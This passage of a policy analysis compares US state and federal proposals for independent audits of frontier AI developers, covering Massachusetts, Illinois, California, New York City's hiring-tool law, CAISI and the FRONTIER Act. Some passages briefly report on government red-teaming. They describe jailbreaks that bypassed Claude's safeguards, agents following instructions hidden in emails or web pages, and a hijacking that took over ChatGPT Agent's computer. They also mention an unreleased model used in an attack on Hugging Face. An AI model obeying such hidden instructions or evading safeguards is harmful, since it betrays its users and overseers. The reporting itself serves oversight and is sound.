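The Massachusetts plan would probably have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if that model was materially more capable than the company's public ones. But the plan would not have stopped the tests; *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

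#### Why the companies disagree

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts plan, and OpenAI opposes it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI. Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs in North America, explained the endorsement at an event Anthropic sponsored: "AI companies should not be grading their own homework." Peters also says in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) that the government needs the power to act on an evaluator's findings, which is more than the plan provides.

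The plan also resembles the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which called for independent evaluators to review each developer's risk report. The California committee's analysis quotes the framework at length, and several passages from it reappear nearly verbatim in the Massachusetts amendment, such as the instruction to assess the "appropriateness and materiality" of redactions. The similarity does not show who drafted the amendment, but it helps to explain Anthropic's enthusiasm. Anthropic already writes risk reports and has had METR review one, so the new duties would disrupt it less than they would disrupt a competitor that does neither. Legislators should therefore not treat Anthropic's support as evidence that the burden on other developers would be small, though none of this makes the proposal worse on its merits.

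OpenAI first objects that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers fear. The amendment ties evaluations to calendar dates and the publication of risk reports, and no release has to wait for an evaluator's approval. Any delay would therefore be indirect, such as when engineers are busy answering questions or the company prefers not to launch a model shortly before a critical report. These burdens are real but much smaller than those of a licensing system.

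The second objection is inconsistency. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, wants every state to adopt the Illinois approach and told Ryan that differing rules mean "confusion" rather than safety. Since the annual audits in Massachusetts and Illinois are nearly identical, a company could probably use much of the same work for both. The main disagreement is over the additional evaluation in Massachusetts. Fowler compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection of the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison is fair about the effort involved, but it overstates the independence of the Illinois audit, because a car inspector applies the state's checklist while the Illinois auditor mostly applies one written by the AI developer.

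#### A bill within a bill

Whether the plan becomes law depends on matters that have little to do with AI. The House passed its economic development bill, which had no provisions on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). On 24 July the Senate passed its own version, a $575.4 million borrowing package that also changed a tax rebate law (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Six negotiators from the two chambers, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July.

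Until this year, the end of July was effectively the deadline for such deals. New rules allow legislators to hold formal votes on negotiated bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), so the talks could continue into the winter. They were still stuck on 3 December. The House's chief negotiator said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Unfinished bills die when the session ends on 5 January. Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to agree. In a package this large, the negotiators could easily give up the AI section to settle a dispute about something else.

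#### Would Massachusetts be first?

Ryan calls the 120-day reviews a first for a US state, and Mendelsohn's title makes a similar claim. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, had already described Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, claims a first for California too in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

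All of these can be true because they refer to different activities. Illinois was the first state to require a compliance audit of frontier developers, and California was the first to set up a voluntary scheme for designating evaluators. Massachusetts would be the first to require outsiders to judge for themselves how dangerous a frontier model is, though not the first to require independent evaluation in the broad sense. It could also be the first state where an evaluator starts work, because the amendment's duties would begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies, and the Illinois audits begin a year later.

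### The laws side by side

The table includes New York City's Local Law 144, a law on hiring software that is several years older than the others.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Activity | Mandatory? | Start | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Disclosure only | Yes, but outside evaluation is optional | 1 January 2026 | In force |
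| California SB 813 | Evaluators seeking designation as IVOs | Risk assessment, if a company requests it | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls needed under state law | Compliance audit | Registration is; being audited is not | 1 January 2029 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit | Yes | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed July 2026 |
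| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Disclosure only | Yes, but without an outside audit | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| New York A. 11636 | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit | Would be | 30 days after enactment, once the RAISE Act is in force | In committee |
| Massachusetts S.3228, Section 164 | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy assessment every 120 days, with access for model testing | Would be | From 1 January 2027 | In negotiation between the chambers |
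| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Yearly statistical test for bias | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 | In force |

### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is the best evidence so far of what happens when an American government requires independent AI audits. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell the people being screened about the tool.

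The auditor tests the tool itself by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the audit does not judge whether the result is acceptable. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

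*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The audit duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". It also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to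 publish.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law mainly in response to complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The department checked 32 companies itself and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

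Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, and the city had no list of who should have complied. These two conditions seem to have affected the number of audits more than the quality of auditing did. The fines, which start at up to $500, were too small to give hesitant employers much reason to be careful.

Illinois has avoided much of this. Its computing and revenue thresholds leave less room for interpretation than a phrase about human judgment. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, a journalist can compare that list with the companies' websites and see who has not published a report. An unlisted company could still claim to fall below the thresholds, and only the company has exact records of its training runs.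 But so few companies train models on this scale that a missing one would be much easier to notice than one missing employer among thousands.

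## What does the federal government do now, and what would Congress add?

No federal law requires frontier developers to let outsiders examine their models. CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, tests some models, but only with the developers' consent. The most developed proposal in Congress would require larger developers to hire auditors and the very largest to pay for an outside judgment of whether their precautions are good enough. It would also stop states from setting their own requirements on the same subjects.

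### How federal testing began

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report the training to the government and share the results of their safety tests. State laws and federal bills have since adopted the same threshold. Biden's administration also set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop ways of testing such models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute and its agreements with companies remained in place.

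The institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and had published the results. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them, and in most cases these worked.

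In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But he kept the voluntary agreements and told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to compare American models with foreign ones.

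CAISI's best-known publication is one of those comparisons, a September 2025 report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One test was for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the company's models. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American leadership. The measurements may well be sound, but the report is weak evidence that CAISI could publish equally unwelcome findings about an American company.

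CAISI's work with American companies has been less public and probably more useful. In 2025 its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, the testers could take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No law required OpenAI to allow the test or act on the results.

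The government has also tried to improve the tests themselves. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers have not seen the data, their models cannot score well by having learned the answers in training, which is a common weakness of public benchmarks. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. The partnership gives the government expertise, but Meta, which trains large models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Someone other than Scale needs to check its benchmarks before the government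 relies on them to judge Meta or Meta's competitors.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The centre, which has done most of its work so far as CAISI, was renamed for a second time and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What a government tester can and cannot do

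The main advantage of a government tester is access to classified information. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and American law restricts that knowledge to people with security clearances. A private evaluator without cleared staff could not grade the answers. Partly for this reason, the institute formed a task force in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the national laboratories. A government tester can also warn the agencies that defend American networks, and it does not depend on developers' fees.

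But CAISI has less power than most government safety bodies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can buy access to a released model, much as the highway agency can buy a car from a dealer, but it can test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, only if the developer provides it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute shows that even a developer with a good record of cooperation can refuse access.

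Funding also limits CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, so 25 investigations on that scale would use up CAISI's annual budget before it paid any staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November the White House did not answer a reporter's specific questions about the centre.

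The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

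Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do little for the public if CAISI still published nothing. A president can also reasonably want to hear quickly about a dangerous model. To meet both concerns, the centre could brief the White House first but be required to publish its methods and main findings by a fixed date, with secrets removed. CAISI has no such requirement, so although it is independent of the companies, it is not independent of officials who want them to succeed.

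### The White House's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that also created a voluntary framework for frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The framework asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had until then been suspicious of safety testing.

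The request is modest, though. It is for at most thirty days, so a company that offered a week would still be within the order's terms. A company can also refuse altogether. The request doesn't cover models that a company never releases, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework. It did not release the document, name the measurements or say when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. There are good reasons to hide particular test questions, since a developer could train a model on them, but those reasons do not apply to the list of risks, the time allowed or what officials do after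 a bad result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how rigorously a model that has "been through" the framework was tested. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the objection applies equally to a secret test.

The 29 September accord extended the voluntary approach, with large companies promising to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promise. A few days after the accord, Trump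 announced a "Super Intelligence Force" whose stated purpose is to keep America in the lead (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). He has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill (H.R. 9925), would replace some of these promises with duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. Obernolte and the cosponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who helped write the bill.

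The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and some of them cited the break-in to argue for moving quickly. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

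The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | None required |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; file a yearly disclosure statement | Annual compliance audit |
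| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Respond in writing to the examiner's recommendations | Annual compliance audit, and a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

Spending includes the cost of training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. A company's totals also include its affiliates' spending and revenue. Google and OpenAI would clearly be in the top tier.

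These thresholds cover somewhat different companies than state law does. Suppose the fictional Tern Labs has earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI. It would fall below Illinois's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, but the federal bill would require it to hire an auditor. That seems sensible, because a company can build a dangerous model well before it has many customers. But a company must meet both federal thresholds to enter the middle tier, so one that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model and sold almost nothing would need no audit, although its model might be as capable as Google's.

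The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires officials to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when they review the figures every two years. Those improvements let developers train an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If training a dangerous model one day takes only 10^25 operations, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

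#### The middle tier's audit

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is a compliance audit on nearly the same terms as Illinois's. The federal version could still be stricter, because the government would have some control over the contents of the framework that the auditor checks a company against. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. Tern's framework, which ignored internal use, would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model in-house, and the Under Secretary could add detail, such as a requirement to monitor internal cybersecurity tests.

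How far this goes would depend on the regulations. If the minimum requirements only repeated the Act's headings, Tern could keep its 80 per cent limit on a multiple-choice virology test without justifying it. If developers had to justify their limits with evidence, Tern would have to support that limit, but the auditor would have no duty to judge whether the evidence was convincing.

#### The top tier's assessment

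A very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate under the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover both the models the developer releases and those it uses only in-house. The developer would have to give the IVO access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.

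If Tern grew into this tier, the IVO could object to its virology test, its filter and its silence on internal use. In the middle tier, Tern would receive a clean audit with the same model and the same defects. The sponsors defend tiers as a way to spare smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the bill lets them build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". His argument works well for companies that train ordinary models, but it is weaker for a middle-tier developer that has spent up to $10 billion on AI, since an adequacy assessment would cost a tiny fraction of that.

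The duty to retain an IVO has a less certain start date than the bill's other requirements. Compliance audits would begin one year after enactment for companies that already qualify, but the IVO duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity for the work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first license followed immediately, the largest developers would need an IVO about 18 months after enactment. The duty could be delayed indefinitely if no applicant satisfied the Under Secretary or an administration was slow to approve one. A fixed date, with CAISI as the fallback assessor, would remove that risk, though CAISI would need far more staff.

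#### Model testing remains mostly voluntary

Neither the audit nor the assessment necessarily involves running the model. The framework must explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed its risk thresholds and whether its safeguards work. This requirement is slightly firmer than California's SB 53 because it implies that the developer uses a third party. But the bill does not list tests, set a minimum number of them, or give the government a right to examine a model before release. An IVO would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and those might include extensive testing or very little.

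The bill also does not mention CAISI. If it became law, the Under Secretary would regulate developers and license IVOs, and CAISI would apparently keep testing models by agreement. The two offices would be in the same department, so they could share results, but the bill does not direct them to. The Under Secretary would also start without a dedicated budget. The bill lets the office charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of their disclosure statements, but authorises no money for writing rules or vetting evaluators.

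### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much longer proposal that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft also covered schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research. According to the sponsors' summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it handled evaluation differently in ways that would affect almost everyone involved.

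The draft would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. CAISI would have tested AI systems, written voluntary standards and licensed the IVOs. Experienced testers are well placed to judge who else is competent to test, but giving CAISI the licensing role would have made its leadership troubles a problem for every evaluator in the country.

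The draft had one main revenue threshold, $500 million, in place of the July bill's two upper tiers. Every large developer above it would have needed a licensed IVO both to audit its compliance and to assess the adequacy of its framework. The July bill therefore extends audits to smaller developers but requires assessments for fewer. A company that earns $1 billion a year and spends $3 billion on AI over three years would have needed both an audit and an assessment under the draft, but would need only an audit under the bill. The draft also protected employees who report violations of federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act omits this protection, which is a loss for outside evaluation because evaluators often depend on staff to tell them which records to request.

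Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a cosponsor, says he supported the draft so that Congress could develop a better bill, and that researchers, experts and advocates improved it. That process is clearest in the changes to preemption, though different groups will like different changes.

### What would happen to the state laws

Congress has struggled most with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have replaced state rules with almost no federal regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal for a single national framework. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration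 still needs a court or Congress to do it.

The June draft would have blocked any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, but only for three years. An AI safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject and has no end date. It would take three functions from the states where they concern catastrophic risk:

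- requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, test results and models' capabilities;
- requiring third parties to audit, evaluate or certify developers, or developers to give them access;
- requiring developers to report safety incidents to a state.

Most of the state provisions on frontier models fall within that list. The bill would displace the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. It would also block the Massachusetts plan and New York's A. 11636 if either passed. The bill blocks obligations on developers, so California's two laws on evaluators might survive, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors. But an auditor register would matter little for frontier models if no state could require audits of them. New York City's audits of hiring software would continue, since they concern discrimination.

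The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and the word "new" may cause litigation. California could argue that the obligations in SB 53 are not new, because the law has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors say they want a uniform national standard, which suggests that they meant to displace existing laws too, but they could say so more plainly.

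States would keep some influence. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children, apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, and decide what their own agencies buy. A large state could apparently refuse to buy AI from any company without a recent adequacy assessment, so a company that wanted the contract would have to get one. State attorneys general could choose to receive audit reports and incident notices, and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that skipped its audit for a month could owe about $30 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

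#### The case for one national rule

The sponsors' main argument is that companies should not have to satisfy what Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer trains one model and offers it throughout the country. If Massachusetts requires an assessment every 120 days, California designates its own evaluators and New York accredits others, the company may pay several organisations to study the same model, and its engineers will spend time explaining the same safeguards to each. The strictest state would in practice set the rule for the other 49, whose residents had no vote on it.

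Another argument is that the federal government, rather than states such as Illinois or New York, should have the main responsibility for deciding whether a model endangers national security. The worst risks involve weapons and foreign attackers, and the federal government has intelligence on these that no state agency can match. Federal officials can also negotiate with other countries.

The patchwork of state rules is still small, because the three state laws closely match and only one requires an audit. The burden of conflicting rules is therefore mostly a prediction about future laws. That prediction is plausible, given how far the Massachusetts plan goes beyond its neighbours, but it does not justify preemption on any terms.

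#### The case against

The most practical objection is about timing. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no delay, so it would apparently block state requirements on the day the bill became law. The federal duty to publish and follow a framework would begin a year later, and the assessments later still. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, California's framework rules would lapse a year before the federal duty began. Federal compliance audits would begin at about the same time as those in Illinois, so Illinois would lose little. But Massachusetts would lose assessments that could start in 2027, and the federal replacement would probably not begin before the middle of 2028.

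Washington might not use the powers it takes under the FRONTIER Act. A state whose own regulator does nothing can at least look to other states, but under the Act a single Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the minimum requirements and decide which evaluators could work. CAISI's record in 2026 does not inspire confidence in the same department, since CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing, and its senior staff were leaving for the White House. State attorneys general could sue a developer that broke the federal rules, but they could not strengthen weak rules or license an IVO.

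States have also done the experimenting with AI laws, and the federal bill has much in common with theirs. If Congress had blocked state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer working examples to copy. Permanent preemption would end this experimentation before anyone knows how often evaluators should report or which tests to trust.

These objections apply more to the terms of preemption than to preemption itself. Congress could let each state requirement stand until its federal counterpart takes effect, which would close the gap with little burden on developers. It could restore the three-year limit from the June draft, so that members would have to review the results before renewing preemption. Or it could set a national minimum and allow stricter state rules, though that would give up most of the uniformity that attracted the companies and several of the sponsors. The first change is the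 easiest to defend, because even a firm supporter of one national rule has little reason to want a year without any rule in effect.

### Other proposals and the calendar

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Of these, the VET AI Act (S. 2615) deals most directly with the quality of evaluation. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, want NIST to write voluntary guidelines for developers that test their own systems and for outside evaluators. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for evaluators, and NIST would study whether the country has enough evaluators.

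No developer would have to follow the VET AI Act's guidelines or hire an evaluator. But the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches, of which AI has few, and the guidelines would supply an agreed account of good practice. The VET AI Act's bar on common ownership would also rule out some evaluators. Scale, for example, would probably not qualify as an independent evaluator of Meta. The two bills could work well together if NIST issued its guidelines first and the mandatory audits began a year or two later.

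Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework in October 2026. Her position matters because most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so a federal evaluation law will need votes from both parties.

| Proposal | Outside evaluation | Federal body | Effect on state law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
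| Great American AI Act | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment for developers with over $500 million in revenue | CAISI, with $100 million a year | Blocks laws aimed at model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Compliance audit for the middle and top tiers; adequacy assessment for the top tier | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Blocks state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date | Introduced 23 July 2026; no House floor vote by mid-September |
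| VET AI Act, S. 2615 | Voluntary | NIST | None | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That left a November election and a short session before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days before the Massachusetts session ends. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Sponsors could reintroduce the same text the next week, but it would get a new number, return to committee and need the support of a newly elected House.

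## What must be evaluated, when, and against what level of risk?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors will need to know what to examine, when, and how much risk is too much.

Congress has not settled what must be evaluated, when, or against what level of risk. By early December it had three serious proposals on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan has thus dropped preemption, the most disputed part of the July bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined her new version. The July bill, as introduced in the House, is still instructive because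 it was an attempt to write an acceptable level of risk into law.

### The model, the product and the company

An evaluator at the fictional Tern Labs could examine the bare model, the model with its safeguards on, the chatbot customers use, or how the company makes decisions.

Tests of the bare model give the best evidence of what a thief or a rogue employee could do with it. They matter most if Tern publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards. But these tests overstate the danger from an ordinary customer, who has to get past the filter first. They can also understate what the model can do, since a customer may connect it to search tools or laboratory software that the testers never tried.

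Developers usually test safeguards as a separate step. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which a company first assesses what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may support either stage. A result from the second stage is valid only while the safeguards stay the same. For example, if Tern loosened its filter after biologists complained that it blocked legitimate work, the old result would no longer apply.

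Testing the finished chatbot comes closest to testing what the public uses, but it reveals little about other products built on the same model. CDT notes that the uses and misuses of those products are hard to predict. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied how evaluators work and concluded in *Under the radar* (2024) that evaluations alone cannot establish the safety of a model, the systems built on it or their use in real conditions.

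Evaluating a company involves asking who may use its model, who reads the logs and who can stop a release. OpenAI's decision to run cybersecurity tests without its monitors was a failure by the company that no test of the model would have exposed. But a conscientious safety committee can still approve a dangerous model if the tests it relies on are poor. Evaluators therefore need to examine both the company and the model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) finds that few evaluation resources address both how developers build and deploy a system and what the system then does.

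The July FRONTIER Act focuses mostly on the company. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees this as a strength, because controls on the model would miss later customisation and the model might not always be the right thing to regulate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is sympathetic to critics who argue that constraining models holds back useful applications and prevents little harm. Their argument is strong for hiring software, where the harm depends largely on how the employer uses it, but weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can guide an amateur through growing a virus is dangerous in almost any product. For catastrophic risk, a standard should therefore cover at least the bare model and the company, as well as the safeguards wherever a developer relies on them to justify a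 release.

### Before release, after changes and on a schedule

An evaluator has the most influence before a model is released, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, which it cannot later recall. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, and an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make participation in an Energy Department testing programme a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a few weeks of testing will not reveal everything that millions of users find in the following year.

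Models also change after release. The July text required a frontier developer to publish a new report with each "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deployed the model, such as a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune it, or the release of its weights. The change counted only if it made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This test is nearly circular, because a developer would have to judge the effect on risk before knowing whether it had to assess the risk. If Tern let its chatbot run laboratory equipment, for example, the model could do much more harm even though its weights were the same. The bill gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write clearer criteria, and a useful first rule would be to treat any new power to act in the outside world as a substantial modification.

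Fixed schedules avoid arguments over what counts as a change, but they work poorly when developers release models often. The July bill required an IVO to report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. Suppose Tern releases a new model every two months. If one came out just after a report, it would be in use for nearly six months before the next report was due, and Tern would have released two newer models by then. A yearly audit would cover six models, most of them already out of date.

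To deal with this, the bill required an IVO to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These additions are sensible, but the bill gave an IVO access "upon request", and an IVO cannot request access to a model it has not heard about. A duty to tell the IVO about every new model and every large change would fix that with little extra work. No reporting schedule could have stopped an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, but a periodic assessment can check whether a company has continuous monitoring, which might stop such an attack.

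### Models that nobody outside has used

A developer's strongest model is often one it has not released. Employees may use it for months, sometimes without the filters used for customers, and may use it to build the next model. It may also have access to the company's code, computers and passwords. Evaluation that starts at release comes after much of the danger has passed or the harm has happened.

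The July FRONTIER Act required large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. It also required the IVO's assessment of the largest companies to cover internal use. But developers would write the summaries themselves, and an IVO might not see a model until staff had been using it for some time.

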